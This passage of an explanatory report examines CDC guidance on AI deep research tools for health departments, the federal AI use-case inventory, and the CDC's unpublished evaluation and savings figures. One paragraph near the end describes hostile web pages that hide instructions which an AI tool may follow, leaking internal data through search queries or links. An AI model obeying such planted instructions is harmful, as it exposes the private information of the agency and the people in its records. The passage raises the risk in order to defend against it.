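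After six runs, the epidemiologist has a table with five facts for each state, or at least 30 cells, and opens the official text cited for each cell. The link has to work, and the section it leads to has to support the entry. *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents with web and case-law search on 413 legal research questions written by lawyers. In 4.3 per cent of the runs, the answer met every content requirement but failed because a cited link was invalid or did not lead to the authority claimed.

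The rule must also be current. States sometimes leave expired provisions in their codes, and Afane and colleagues found that AI tools could report them as current law. One tool gave a Michigan formula for unemployment benefits that applied only to benefit years beginning before October 2000. They also found that a tool searching only statutes missed rules that appeared only in regulations or agency policy. A "not found" in the measles table therefore needs as much checking as a positive entry. A call to the other state's immunisation programme may be quicker than another search.

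An AI tool can also cite a real rule from the wrong state. Feng (2026), in *Right Number, Wrong State?*, asked two AI models for three Medicaid income limits in every state and the District of Columbia, 153 items in all. GPT-5.6 Sol gave another jurisdiction's current value on both attempts for 25 items, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so for 10. Neither model could search the web, so the results do not directly apply to deep research. But the tool that cited the old Michigan formula could search state law and still cited the wrong state's provisions in two cases. These errors are easy to miss because the number or wording looks right, so the epidemiologist should check each entry against that state's own text.

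Comparisons made by people also have gaps. Afane and colleagues used a compilation by attorneys at the US Department of Labor as their answer key and found 135 correct answers that the attorneys had missed. If the tool finds a rule that is missing from a trusted table, the epidemiologist should look up the rule before deleting it.

After the lawyer reviews the wording, the epidemiologist can run a final prompt that compares only the verified rows. The department saves all seven prompts, the original reports, the dates, the model version and a note of each correction. The corrections show how often the tool was wrong on the department's kind of work.

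### Disclosing the use of AI

The CDC advises agencies to disclose AI use in public-facing or significant outputs, and a briefing for legislators is both. It does not provide model wording. In a notice about its own website, the CDC says that it sometimes uses generative AI to help create public content, including fact sheets and graphics, and that its experts review the material in every case. Readers cannot tell from the notice which pages involved AI.

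The US Geological Survey (USGS), another federal science agency, asks for more. Its scientists should name the type of tool, give version information and explain what they used it for and how much. They remain responsible for the content and cannot list an AI tool as an author. The Utah department could follow that pattern with a note under the table:

> Staff used a deep research tool (name and version, 1 December 2026) to find and tabulate these rules. An epidemiologist checked every entry against the official text, and the department's lawyer reviewed the wording.

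Legislators learn more from this than they would from a general notice, and it puts the department on record as having done the checks. If the epidemiologist later turned the table into a journal article, the journal's own policy on AI would apply.

### How the advice changes with the facts

Suppose the epidemiologist also wants to know which students exposed in a current outbreak would have to stay home under each state's rule, and has a list of their names, schools and vaccination records. The list contains sensitive data, so it cannot go into an external tool that the department has not approved for such data. The simplest solution is to use deep research to find the rules and the department's own secure system to apply them to the students.

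Deep research might be able to reach the student list without anyone uploading it if the department has connected its shared files to ChatGPT. OpenAI says the tool now has automatic access to eligible connected applications when their permissions and the workspace settings allow it. The epidemiologist should therefore check which sources the tool can reach before starting a run. The prompt itself can also identify someone, for example by mentioning an unvaccinated seven-year-old at the only school in a small town.

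If the health officer needs the comparison in two hours, the CDC advises against using deep research. Even if the tool produced the table instantly, checking its 30 cells at five minutes each would take two and a half hours. The epidemiologist could instead call colleagues in two of the states and give the health officer a shorter comparison based on what they send. A list of links to the statutes, marked as unchecked, would also be less misleading than an unchecked table that looks finished.

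A request for measles incidence rates in the six states conflicts with the condition on statistical rigour. Deep research tools can combine figures that do not belong together, even if they get the arithmetic right, as they may because they can often run code. If a state has 30 cases among 600,000 children, the rate is 5 per 100,000 children. Dividing the same 30 cases by a total population of 3 million gives 1 per 100,000, and both figures look plausible in a table. News reports may also count probable cases that the official total leaves out. An analyst should calculate the rates from surveillance data with a saved script, and could use deep research to find out how each state defines a case.

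### The CDC's sample prompts

The guidance includes six sample prompts, each with a stated intent. In three of them, the intent is more cautious than the prompt, or the prompt conflicts with the CDC's conditions.

The legal sample is the clearest conflict. It is meant to identify legal considerations in an agreement and highlight areas that usually need a lawyer's review, but the prompt tells the tool to "decide whether it is impermissible for CDC to agree to certain terms". The CDC lists legal decisions among the tasks that count against using deep research. The prompt also asks the tool to explain its determinations "briefly", which would give the lawyer less reasoning to check. Unsigned agreements are often not public, in which case the rules on non-public data also apply.

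The prompt names the CDC, and a state agency would have to change more than the name to use it. A federal agency generally cannot promise to cover a contractor's unlimited future losses, because federal law bars it from committing money that Congress has not provided. A county health department needs an answer based on state law and its own contracting rules.

Current legal agents are not reliable enough for such decisions. Drozdov and colleagues tested 13 models released between February and June 2026, and the best answered 42.9 per cent of the questions fully correctly. Across all the models, 20.4 per cent of answers were fully correct when a question required reconciling several or conflicting authorities, compared with 29.9 per cent for the other questions. Deciding whether a contract term is lawful often requires such reconciliation. A prompt closer to the CDC's stated intent would ask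 the tool to list the clauses on liability, data ownership and termination, quote the laws that may apply to each, and mark the questions for a lawyer.

The laboratory sample concerns a validation plan, which sets out how a laboratory will show that a test works. The stated intent is to draft an outline, cite the relevant sections of the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments (CLIA), and require an expert quality review. CLIA sets the federal standards for laboratories that test human samples. In the prompt, the user tells the tool to make the analysis pipeline "CLIA compliant" but does not ask for citations to particular sections or require an expert review.

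A deep research tool cannot make a laboratory's analysis compliant by writing a report. The laboratory has to run samples with known results through its own equipment and software and measure how often the answers are right and how much they vary. This also requires the statistical rigour that the CDC says deep research lacks. A specialist would also notice smaller errors in the prompt, which refers to a "CLIA certified test", although CLIA certificates go to laboratories, and writes *E. coli* O157 with a zero instead of the letter O. The tool could still produce a useful outline if the user asked for one, with a citation for each step and blanks for the laboratory's own results.

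The sample prompt on Tribal Nations is too broad. It covers history and treaties, current collaborations, health needs, and ways to build trust across the United States, with no time limit. The country has more than 570 federally recognised tribes. If the CDC followed its own prompting advice, it would split this into at least four requests and narrow each to a region or a few nations. The prompt also refers to treaties with state and local governments, although Tribal Nations signed most of their treaties with the United States and usually make compacts or other agreements with states. Explaining how a treaty affects a state's authority over public health would again require a legal interpretation.

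The CDC adds in a footnote that researchers should consult Tribal partners and follow the principles of Indigenous data sovereignty, under which Indigenous peoples govern data about themselves. This is the most important advice for the task, because much of what a web search finds about a nation's priorities may come from outsiders. A health department could use deep research to review a nation's published health plan and existing agreements before a first meeting. It should then ask the nation about its priorities, and ask permission before publishing anything about them.

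The other three samples fit the conditions better. One is a request for a summary of news about outbreaks of a chosen disease in a chosen period, including "local sentiment", though a few quotes from worried parents would be weak evidence of what residents think. Another is a request for a short explanation of rapid risk assessments. In the last, the tool searches for chemicals that researchers have used to study how norovirus interacts with human proteins. Many of those studies may be behind paywalls, so the result would be a starting list.

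Health departments are likely to copy the samples, since adapting an example is easier than working through 12 conditions. Someone who copied the legal prompt from the CDC's page would be ignoring the CDC's own advice. The CDC could fix this by rewriting the prompts to match the intents it has already published beside them.

### Preparing a health department for AI

The generative AI guidance addresses whether an agency is ready to adopt AI at all. The CDC describes generative AI as "a drafting and synthesis aid, not an authority", and lists signs that an agency should go ahead and signs that it should wait.

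An agency is well placed to adopt AI if it has leadership support, a secure tool it can buy, staff to oversee the work and a review process that can handle AI. It should also know what it hopes to gain and have clear uses with measurable outcomes. Signs that an agency should wait include unresolved legal or privacy questions, no clear governance, no training, missing safeguards for high-risk uses and important partners who are not yet involved. A lack of people to review the output or a timetable too short for proper checking is also a reason to wait.

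A small department, such as a county with two epidemiologists, may have the most to gain from faster research but the least time to check it. Under the CDC's advice, such a county should probably wait or begin with low-stakes tasks, such as tidying up meeting notes. It might also share reviewers with the state or neighbouring counties, although the CDC does not suggest this.

The CDC recommends five steps for agencies that decide to use AI. First, the agency should win leadership support and involve its information technology, legal, privacy, communications and programme staff. Second, it should find a secure tool, perhaps starting with services authorised under FedRAMP, the federal security programme for cloud products, or with tools available through HHS or state purchasing. Third, it should write a short policy on permitted uses, prohibited uses and human review. The CDC points to a Kansas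 Health Institute guide for writing this policy. Fourth, the agency should train staff, including in deep research, and let them learn from each other. Fifth, it should track how people use AI, assess its effects and share what worked.

The order matters most for the second and third steps. Staff can open a free chatbot on their phones before their employer approves any tool, so a department that takes a year to choose one may need an interim policy first. For the last step, the CDC asks agencies to share "successful use cases", but the step would be more useful if they also shared failures. Another health department could learn just as much from a mistake, such as a wrong entry in a measles table.

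The generative AI guidance includes a sixth principle, safety and reliability, which the agentic guidance omits. Under this principle, agencies check outputs for accuracy, completeness and fabrications, and confirm that citations are valid. The agentic guidance covers some of these checks under human oversight but does not mention completeness there. Checking for completeness is at least as important for deep research as for a chatbot, because a long report with dozens of citations can look complete even if it omits a state's regulations.

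### What the guidance leaves out

The CDC calls deep research "particularly well-suited" to some complex public health tasks but gives no error rates for any of them, so a department cannot tell from the guidance whether to expect one wrong entry in a 30-cell table or ten. An average error rate alone would not be enough. In the test by Drozdov and colleagues, the best model earned about 85 per cent of the available credit but got fewer than half of the questions entirely right. For the measles table, the department would want to know both how many cells are wrong and how many states have at least one wrong cell.

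The CDC also does not say who counts as a qualified reviewer, how long a review should take, whether checking a sample of citations is ever enough, or which tool versions its advice is based on. Hoppe told FedScoop that when a technology falls short, it is important to think about what would have to change, so that the CDC can revisit it later, but the guidance does not list such changes for deep research. A health department therefore cannot tell which conditions reflect the weaknesses of 2025 models and which would apply to any model. For example, better software may eventually produce reproducible statistics, but departments will still need permission to use patient records.

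The guidance also doesn't cover security against hostile web pages. A page can contain hidden instructions for an AI model, and a tool that reads the page may follow them. The danger is greater if the tool can also read internal files, because it might include private information in a search query or a link. Before connecting a deep research tool to its files, a department should ask the vendor how the tool guards against these attacks. Where possible, the department should also run web searches separately from work on internal documents.

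The largest gap in the guidance concerns agents that act on other systems. Suppose the Utah department bought an agent that checked the immunisation registry during an outbreak and sent exclusion letters to parents. The 12 conditions would help staff decide whether to let it read the registry, but they would not settle whether a person must approve each letter, which records the agent may change, how staff can stop it, or who calls the family if it wrongly tells a vaccinated child to stay home for three weeks.

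## What the public inventory of AI uses shows

The CDC gives health departments no advice on agents that act on other systems, but it may have such agents itself. The best public record of the AI it uses is the federal use-case inventory, which all agencies except the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies must file each year. President Trump introduced the requirement by executive order in December 2020, and Congress later wrote it into law. The CDC's uses appear in the list that HHS files for all its divisions.

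Agencies had to report their 2025 inventories to OMB by 22 December 2025 and publish them by 28 January 2026. The administration moved the publication deadline from 2 December because of a 43-day government shutdown, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*.

### What an entry contains

OMB defines a use case as a specific scenario in which AI helps an agency do its work, so one tool can have several entries. In the 2024 inventory, for example, an HHS entry for the CDC's chatbot covered only data extraction, in which staff give the chatbot a long text and ask it for particular details.

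For each entry, the agency describes the problem the AI should solve, the benefits it expects and what the system produces. It also names any vendor and reports whether the system involves personal information. There are four possible stages:

- **Pre-deployment:** the agency is still developing or buying the system.
- **Pilot:** staff use it in a limited test.
- **Deployed:** it supports the agency's regular work.
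- **Retired:** the agency has dropped it since the previous inventory. The entry stays on the list for one more year.

Agencies can leave most AI that they use for basic or applied research out of the inventory. OMB also lists 20 common uses that an agency can report collectively, including writing first drafts, generating code and summarising long reports. A CDC epidemiologist who summarises a report with ChatGPT therefore might not increase the CDC's total.

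Agencies can withhold entries that the law protects from disclosure, but OMB does not let them do so to hide inefficiency or avoid embarrassment.

### The CDC's 103 uses

The CDC had 103 AI uses at the end of 2025. That was 23 per cent of the 447 at HHS, which had the longest list of any agency, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026).

The number of CDC uses roughly doubled in a year, but sources differ on the earlier total. Rogers puts it at 50, and Nextgov/FCW's *The CDC placed early bets on AI* (2025) put it at 54. The Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, calculated growth of 87 per cent, which implies 55. The increase was therefore between 87 and 106 per cent. The totals may differ because some leave out retired uses.

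The think tank's figures for the four stages need correcting. Fierce Healthcare's *AI use is surging across HHS, jumping 148% at the FDA* printed them as percentages, giving the CDC 29 per cent in pre-deployment, 31 per cent in pilots, 35 per cent deployed and 8 per cent retired. These add up to 103, which is too far above 100 for rounding to explain but exactly matches the number of CDC uses. The figures for the National Institutes of Health (NIH) add up to 124, the total in Federal News Network's *NIH expands AI pilots amid staffing reductions* (2026). Those for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) add up to only 67, so as percentages they would leave a third of its uses without a stage. The numbers are almost certainly counts, and the correct shares are:

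| HHS division | Pre-deployment | Pilot | Deployed | Retired | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDC | 29 (28%) | 31 (30%) | 35 (34%) | 8 (8%) | 103 |
| NIH | 35 (28%) | 21 (17%) | 48 (39%) | 20 (16%) | 124 |
| Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services | 40 (55%) | 14 (19%) | 16 (22%) | 3 (4%) | 73 |
| FDA | 13 (19%) | 12 (18%) | 42 (63%) | 0 | 67 |

By these counts, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, which runs the two big public insurance programmes, was the only one of the four agencies with most of its uses still in pre-deployment. Fierce Healthcare, however, reported that most uses at the four agencies were at that stage.

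CDC staff were using AI in 66 of the 103 cases in the inventory, and nearly half of those were pilots. Another 29 were not yet in use and the CDC had dropped the other eight, though it describes all 103 as "AI solutions" that it has "generated". About 58 per cent of the CDC's entries were in pre-deployment or pilots, which is similar to the share across the federal government. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) puts that share at nearly 60 per cent of entries where agencies gave a stage.

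### The agentic entries

According to FedScoop, almost 10 per cent of the CDC's AI uses in 2025 were agentic, which is about ten entries. They made up roughly a third of the agentic uses at HHS, so the department had about 30. The CDC therefore had a larger share of the department's agents than of its AI uses overall. A year earlier, the whole federal government had reported only a handful of AI agents.

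One of the CDC's agentic entries is OpenAI's Deep Research. FedScoop's *HHS’s reported AI uses soar, including pilots to address staff ‘shortage’* reports that the CDC listed the tool as a pilot and cited an internal study in which 94 per cent of prompts were successful. By March 2026, Hoppe was saying that the CDC had begun to deploy it where it had worked well, so the inventory's "pilot" label may already have been out of date.

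Other parts of HHS use the term "agentic" for quite different software. The Health Resources and Services Administration was preparing an agent to help answer freedom of information requests, and NIH one for staff questions about ethics rules. The Administration for Children and Families, which is responsible for migrant children who arrive without a parent, has an agentic system from the data company Palantir. It pulls details about parents from free text and checks whether the border agency has sent everything it should. This is useful, though much of it resembles ordinary data extraction.

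The number of agentic entries therefore does not show how many CDC systems can change a record or send a message without someone approving it first. To find out, a reader would need to compare what each system produces, which HHS publishes in its yearly files.

### What the count leaves out

OMB asks agencies what benefits they expect from each use, but not what benefits they have measured. The inventory has no field for error rates, so a tool that misses half of all outbreaks could have almost the same entry as one that catches nearly all of them. It also has no field for the number of users, so a chatbot that thousands of people open every day can count as much toward the total as a program that two analysts run once a month.

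Growth is also hard to interpret, because agencies can list more uses without using more AI. NASA listed 18 uses in 2024 and 425 in 2025. Its spokeswoman, Jennifer Dooren, told FedScoop that the increase did not reflect any major change in its use of AI. NASA had started to include research and development projects that it had previously left out. The Bipartisan Policy Center warned that some of the increase at HHS may come from new reporting requirements.

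Even the growth rate for the whole government depends on the baseline. Government Executive compared 3,611 uses in 2025 with 1,757 in 2024 and reported an increase of 105 per cent, while Brookings calculated 69 per cent. The 1,757 figure seems to come from an early version of the 2024 list, since Government Executive (2025) reported just over 1,700 uses as of the December 2024 deadline, when 37 agencies had filed.

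The best check for the CDC would be to match the two years' entries and see which projects were new. But HHS left out the identification numbers in 2025, so anyone matching entries has to rely on names and descriptions, which can change. OMB is partly responsible, because it requires agencies to assign the numbers but lets them remove that column from the public version.

Some of the growth in the CDC's list probably also reflects greater use of AI. CDC staff gained access to several new AI products in 2025, and the agency carried out its Deep Research evaluation that year. But the doubling of the list does not mean that the CDC used twice as much AI.

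### Privacy and preparation

Valerie Wirtschafter, who wrote the Brookings report, told FedScoop that the HHS inventory was among the more detailed for 2025. She was glad that the public could see which problems the department was trying to solve. Other specialists were more critical.

Cody Venzke, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, said that "many, many fields" were blank or marked as too sensitive to publish. He was particularly concerned about the privacy assessments that the E-Government Act requires. FedScoop reported that agencies must also make these assessments public. Only one entry in the HHS inventory showed where to find the assessment.

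Some of the missing links are harmless, because a tool that reads only published articles may not need an assessment, and one assessment can cover several systems. But HHS marked some assessments as forthcoming and others as not publicly available, so tools that don't handle personal data cannot explain all the gaps. For an agent with access to vaccination records, the assessment would be one of the few documents where a parent could learn what the agent does with a child's data.

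Quinn Anex-Ries, a policy analyst at the Center for Democracy and Technology, questioned whether HHS had prepared for so much growth, having found little sign of additional groundwork in its AI strategy and compliance plan. HHS does mention strategic goals and potential metrics for tracking progress in the compliance plan. But it released the strategy less than three weeks before the inventory was due at OMB, so many of the 447 uses must have been under way already. HHS had also dismissed thousands of employees that year, and the CDC's approach to AI depends on having enough qualified people to check the output.

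### No high-impact uses at the CDC

HHS labelled two uses high-impact, neither of them at the CDC. One is a planned system to verify the identity of adults who want to sponsor a migrant child. The other, at the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, also involves identity checks. By comparison, high-impact uses made up 23 per cent of the list at the Department of Homeland Security, 36 per cent at the Justice Department and 59 per cent at the Department of Veterans Affairs, FedScoop reported.

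The low number of high-impact uses at HHS surprised Wirtschafter, since the federal definition includes effects on human health and safety. The department had filed 89 of its uses under health and medical services. The comparison with Veterans Affairs is not entirely fair to the CDC, because Veterans Affairs runs hospitals and the CDC treats hardly any patients. NASA listed almost as many uses as HHS and had just one high-impact use.

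In 2024, HHS had four uses in the Biden administration's equivalents of the high-impact category. At least three were still on the list in 2025, and none of them was labelled high-impact. By comparison, among the uses that Brookings could match across the government, 85 per cent of those with the old labels kept a high-impact designation.

One of the three was the Palantir system for information about separated families. HHS presumed it to be high-impact but then ruled that it was not, because it only extracts data and its output is not a principal basis for decisions. HHS reached the same conclusion about 12 other uses. Anex-Ries noted that the justifications were only two sentences long and asked whether this was a "faithful reading of the definition" or an opportunistic one.

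The definition is part of the problem. Brookings found that two Homeland Security agencies applied it in opposite ways. Immigration and Customs Enforcement ruled out the label when an AI output was not the principal basis for a decision, while Customs and Border Protection used the label even when the output was not the sole basis. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, told FedScoop that it would be easier to ask whether AI is part of the decision-making at all. Under that test, an agent that ranks outbreak alerts would qualify for the label.

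The high-impact label also affects what the public can find out. OMB requires agencies to answer nine further questions about safeguards, but only for high-impact uses that are fully deployed. Both of the HHS uses with that label were in pre-deployment, so the department did not have to answer these questions about any of its AI, including the CDC's 35 deployed uses. Even among deployed high-impact uses across the government, more than 85 per cent lacked some of the required information, according to Brookings.

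HHS has not publicly answered the criticism. FedScoop repeatedly sent the department detailed questions about the inventory and the high-impact label but received no reply.

### The tools staff can use

The AI products available to CDC staff have changed several times since HHS compiled the inventory. The department gave all its employees ChatGPT in September 2025. It added Anthropic's Claude in December, according to FedScoop's *HHS to make sole-source award to Anthropic ahead of broader AI competition* (2026). FedScoop reported that Jim O'Neill, then deputy secretary, suggested staff ask both a question and "compare the responses".

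That was possible for only about three months. The president ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products after the company and the Trump administration could not agree on limits to the military's use of Claude. HHS told its staff to stop using Claude on 2 March 2026, according to Reuters' *State Department switches to OpenAI as US agencies start phasing out Anthropic* (2026). NOTUS's *HHS Tells Employees to Stop Using Anthropic's Claude* quotes an FDA employee as saying the decision would "basically wipe out 18 months of efforts". An HHS spokeswoman said in Washington Technology's *Agencies begin to shed Anthropic contracts following Trump's directive* (2026) that ChatGPT and Google's Gemini remained available.

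On 26 March a federal court paused the president's order, and GSA, the government's central purchasing agency, restored Anthropic's products to its own services (GSA, 2026). HHS staff had Claude again by October at the latest, when the department was arranging a contract to keep it running. The dispute probably explains why Claude is missing from Rogers's list of four AI tools for CDC staff.

On 8 June 2026, HHS also asked companies for ideas about a short AI pilot for "power users", staff who need more than basic chat and summaries. These staff would get models with agentic abilities, stronger reasoning and room for longer documents, according to Nextgov/FCW's *HHS issues call for AI to support its ‘power users’* (2026).

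Later that month HHS invited proposals, due on 2 July. It planned to run pilots with several companies in parallel, each with up to 1,000 users and an option to expand to 10,000, according to Washington Technology's *HHS to pit AI vendors against each other in parallel pilots* (2026). Users would have unlimited access for a fixed price. HHS also wanted a common unit for measuring AI consumption so it could compare the companies' products before signing a larger contract.

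The pilots could fill a gap in the inventory by recording how much staff use each tool and for what work. HHS also wants to learn which security controls and other safeguards the tools need. Neither Nextgov/FCW nor Washington Technology mentioned any plan to measure how often the tools' answers are correct. Without that measure, HHS couldn't tell whether a heavily used tool is good or only convenient. Experts could grade a sample of each product's output on the same tasks, which would cost little compared with a contract for the whole department.

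## What the CDC's internal studies found

The CDC tried twice in 2025 to measure what generative AI does for its staff. It evaluated OpenAI's Deep Research and estimated how much time and money its own chatbot had saved. It relies on both studies in its advice to health departments but has published neither, so outsiders have only a few headline figures and some short descriptions.

### The Deep Research evaluation

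The main result, from the CDC's inventory entry for the tool as quoted by FedScoop, was that "94% of prompts resulted in successful, high-quality reports". Most of those reports were ready within 30 minutes. In the agentic guidance, the CDC calls the study an "internal exploratory evaluation" and lists kinds of work that suited the tool, including literature synthesis, strategic planning, public communications and comparisons of programmes or regulations. The guidance gives no success rate for any of them.

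Hoppe gave a more mixed account, telling FedScoop that the study was long and that the CDC found "places where it worked and places where it fell short". That is a little hard to reconcile with a failure rate of 6 per cent. If the CDC tried 100 prompts, it had six failures to learn from, yet it lists seven conditions that count against using the tool. It may have run many more prompts, and some of the conditions, such as the one on patient data, need no experiment. But CDC staff may also have found faults in some of the 94 per cent of reports that they counted as successful.

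The CDC does not appear to have published the study since then, and the inventory rules did not require it to explain the figure. OMB's form has a free-text field for the data an agency used to evaluate the model, where the CDC could have described its test prompts, but FedScoop mentions no such description.

### What 94 per cent could mean

The CDC has not said how many prompts it tested. The 94 per cent success rate could come from as few as 16 prompts, since 15 out of 16 rounds to 94. If 47 out of 50 succeeded, the tool's true success rate could plausibly be from about 84 to 98 per cent (a 95 per cent confidence interval). With 470 out of 500, the range would be about 92 to 96 per cent.

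A large sample would not help much if the prompts were unlike the work a health department needs. If the tool succeeded on 98 per cent of news summaries and 70 per cent of legal scans, its overall rate would be 94 per cent in a test with six news summaries for every legal scan and 84 per cent in a test with equal numbers. Volunteers who choose their own test prompts also tend to pick tasks they expect to go well. The CDC hasn't said who chose the prompts or how.

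The meaning of "successful" matters even more. It could mean that the tool finished and produced a readable report, or that an expert verified every statement. If a report makes 50 factual statements, each with a 99 per cent chance of being right, and the errors are independent, it has only about a 61 per cent chance of containing no mistakes. A rater who allows one small error per report could still pass nearly all such reports. That might be reasonable for a strategic planning session, but in a table of state laws, a legislator could rely on the one wrong entry.

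It is also unclear who rated the reports. The person who wrote a prompt can judge quickly whether the result is useful, but it may take a specialist to notice that an important study is missing. The CDC hasn't said whether the raters opened the citations. If they didn't, they could have rated a polished report with a fabricated source as high quality.

The CDC has not described a comparison group. If its epidemiologists produce acceptable reports 99 per cent of the time, the tool is faster but less likely to produce an acceptable one. If an ordinary chatbot with web search succeeds on 93 per cent of the same prompts, web search and a good language model account for most of the tool's success, and the longer deep research run adds little.

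The 30-minute figure applies to "most" of the successful reports, which could mean anything above half, so it is certain only that just over 47 per cent of the prompts led to a good report within half an hour. The figure also presumably covers only the time the tool took to run, not the time staff spent writing the prompt and checking the result.

Rogers states in the slides that the CDC "partnered with OpenAI" on the evaluation. OpenAI may only have supplied accounts and answered technical questions, or it may have helped choose the prompts and judge the reports. The company's interest in a good result does not show that the result was biased, but the CDC could remove the doubt by describing what OpenAI did.

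Researchers can publish these details even for a very small test. *Evaluation Sheet for Deep Research* (2025) tested OpenAI's and Google's tools by having them write surveys of research on Ethiopian, Nigerian and Kenyan languages. Three of the paper's authors rated the reports against a written list of questions, using a published survey paper for each country as a reference. The researchers deliberately included situations in which such tools fail. Readers of the scores can therefore allow for the tiny sample, the raters' lack of independence and the difficulty of the questions.

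The safest interpretation of the CDC's 94 per cent figure is that whoever rated the reports was satisfied with most of them. That is a good reason to continue a pilot, but a health department should not expect 94 per cent of its own reports to be correct. Independent tests that check facts and citations are better evidence of accuracy.

### The chatbot study

In its chatbot study, the CDC estimates that the chatbot saved 41,460 staff hours and over $3.7 million in labour costs, and that each dollar invested brought $6.27 in benefits, a return of 527 per cent. In the farewell post that MeriTalk quoted, Hoppe wrote that the CDC was the first federal agency to "commission" a study of the return on generative AI. The CDC describes the study as an internal analysis, though "commission" might suggest an outside contractor.

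The CDC explains its method only in a footnote, which lists inputs including tokens (the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes), types of task, "industry benchmarks on time savings" and estimated labour rates. The costs cover implementation, infrastructure, the platform, and training and adoption. The CDC does not give a formula, but the inputs suggest that analysts measured staff use of the chatbot for each type of task and multiplied it by the industry benchmark for time saved. They then apparently valued the hours saved at the labour rates and compared the total with the costs.

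Nothing in the list suggests that anyone timed CDC staff. If the benchmark for coding were ten minutes saved per chat and staff had 1,000 chats about code, the estimate would be 167 hours saved, whether the code worked immediately or staff spent the afternoon fixing it. Someone who needed five attempts to get a usable answer might even add more to the estimated savings than someone who needed one.

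The result can therefore be no more reliable than the benchmarks, which the CDC has not named. Some benchmarks are based on little data. Forrester (2024), in a commissioned study of Microsoft's Copilot in the public sector, used five interviewees and a survey of 27 people responsible for AI strategy to construct a fictional government body with 10,000 workers. The CDC may not have used this study, but any general benchmark could be wrong for an agency where several colleagues must clear what a scientist writes, because a faster first draft does not shorten the clearance.

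### Checking the arithmetic

The CDC calculates return as net gain divided by cost, so a benefit of $6.27 per dollar spent is a return of 527 per cent. If the $3.7 million is the whole benefit, the chatbot cost about $590,000, or roughly $59 for each of its approximately 10,000 users. Dividing the $3.7 million by the hours saved gives a labour rate of about $89 an hour, or around $186,000 for a full working year, which is believable for experienced federal scientists if it includes employment benefits.

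Spread over 10,000 people, 41,460 hours is about four hours each. If they saved this time over a year, that is five minutes a week per person, and the total is equivalent to about 20 full-time jobs. Spread over the more than 3 million chats the CDC now counts, the saving is about 50 seconds per chat. Many of those chats probably took place after the analysis, though. If there had been 1.2 million by then, the saving would have been about two minutes per chat. Both figures are small enough to be credible for tasks like rewording a paragraph.

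The chatbot probably paid for itself, unless staff lost a lot of time to mistakes in its answers that the benchmarks missed. It cost so little that if the true savings were half the benchmark estimate, the return would still be about 214 per cent. It would break even at 16 per cent of the estimated savings, or about 40 minutes per user. The exact return of 527 per cent is much less certain.

The CDC also can't spend the $3.7 million on something else, because it still paid staff for the hours they saved. The agency says staff "redirected" those hours to higher-value work, such as planning and decision-making. The benefit depends on what they did with the time, which the CDC has not reported. Saving five minutes a week may not lead to any additional work.

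In the CDC's showcase project, a team used the chatbot to analyse 4,500 quarterly reports from recipients of a national grant programme. The CDC says this saved $500,000 and 5,500 hours, or about 73 minutes per report. If the CDC included the project in its overall estimate, this one team accounted for 13 per cent of the hours saved.

The CDC saved 5,500 hours only if staff would otherwise have read every report by hand, which would have taken almost three people a full year. A busy team might have read a sample of 450 instead, which would put the saving closer to 550 hours. The CDC also calls the AI analysis "more comprehensive", which suggests that staff would not have done the same work without it. Any extra knowledge the team gained about the grant programme may be valuable, but it is not a reduction in labour costs.

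### The period of the savings

The CDC and its officials have given different periods for the same savings. In its generative AI guidance, the CDC puts the savings at upwards of 41,000 hours "annually (based on FY25 usage)". On other pages, it says the $3.7 million was saved "to date". Rogers told a health technology conference that the analysis dated from June 2025 and that staff had had broad access to the chatbot since February 2024, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *AI Drives Federal Efficiency Gains but Magnifies Existing Challenges*. An HHS inventory entry also gives February 2024 as the date the CDC put the chatbot into use.

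Fiscal year 2025 ended in September, so an analysis in June could not have covered all of it. The CDC may have projected several months of use to a full year, or updated the analysis later. The hours could also be the total for the 16 months from February 2024, which would make the annual rate about 31,000 hours, or three hours per user. The overall picture is much the same in each case, but a health department that copies the "annual" figure into its budget request could overstate the likely savings by a third.

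The phrase "to date" is also misleading, because the same web page gives a more recent count of chats. If the savings come from a mid-2025 analysis, they do not include the growth in use since then, or the time staff now spend with ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot instead.

### How review time determines the savings

Neither study shows how much time a deep research tool saves, but a simple model can show what the answer depends on:

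> time saved = manual time − prompting time − review time − (failure rate × redo time)

The following numbers are illustrative. The manual time is the three or four hours that Hoppe gave for a typical deep dive. Assume that writing a good prompt takes 15 minutes and that staff do other work while the tool runs. Assume also that 6 per cent of reports fail, in line with the CDC's evaluation, and that staff then redo the whole task by hand. On average, failures cost 11 minutes for a three-hour task and 14 minutes for a four-hour task. The table shows the time saved for different amounts of review:

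| Review time | Saved on a three-hour task | Saved on a four-hour task |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 124 minutes | 181 minutes |
| 1 hour | 94 minutes | 151 minutes |
| 2 hours | 34 minutes | 91 minutes |
| 3 hours | −26 minutes | 31 minutes |
| 4 hours | −86 minutes | −29 minutes |

Review time affects the time saved more than the failure rate does. If 20 per cent of reports failed instead of 6 per cent, the saving on a four-hour task would fall by 34 minutes. If the review took two and a half hours, the time needed to check the measles table, instead of half an hour, the saving would fall by two hours. With a review that long, the tool would save about an hour on a four-hour task and only four minutes on a three-hour one. The CDC has published something like a failure rate, but no review times.

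The model understates the tool's benefit by counting all review time against the AI. A colleague's report also needs some review, so only the extra checking should count. The model also assumes that reviewers notice every failed report, which overstates the benefit. A department that skipped review entirely would appear to save the most time, but anyone who relied on its reports would bear the consequences of undetected errors. The time reviewers take therefore doesn't show how many errors they catch.

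*Token ROI*, a proposed method for costing AI in healthcare, takes a similar approach. It includes ranges for supervision time and for rework caused by errors, and in its illustrative examples AI's cost advantage changes substantially as these vary. Rogers told the conference that human oversight works only with "a person with the right expertise and, most importantly, time", and warned that without them staff may simply approve what the AI produces.

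The same gap appears in one of the CDC's examples from the states. A state health and human services department used generative AI to analyze transcripts of its planning meetings. Staff reported that this took about 1.5 hours and estimated that analyzing one session by hand would take seven. But people still had to pick out key quotes, clear up passages with poor audio and confirm the themes. The CDC does not say whether the 1.5 hours include this work. If they don't, and the work took three hours, for example, the saving would be 2.5 hours instead of 5.5.

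### Usage and outcomes

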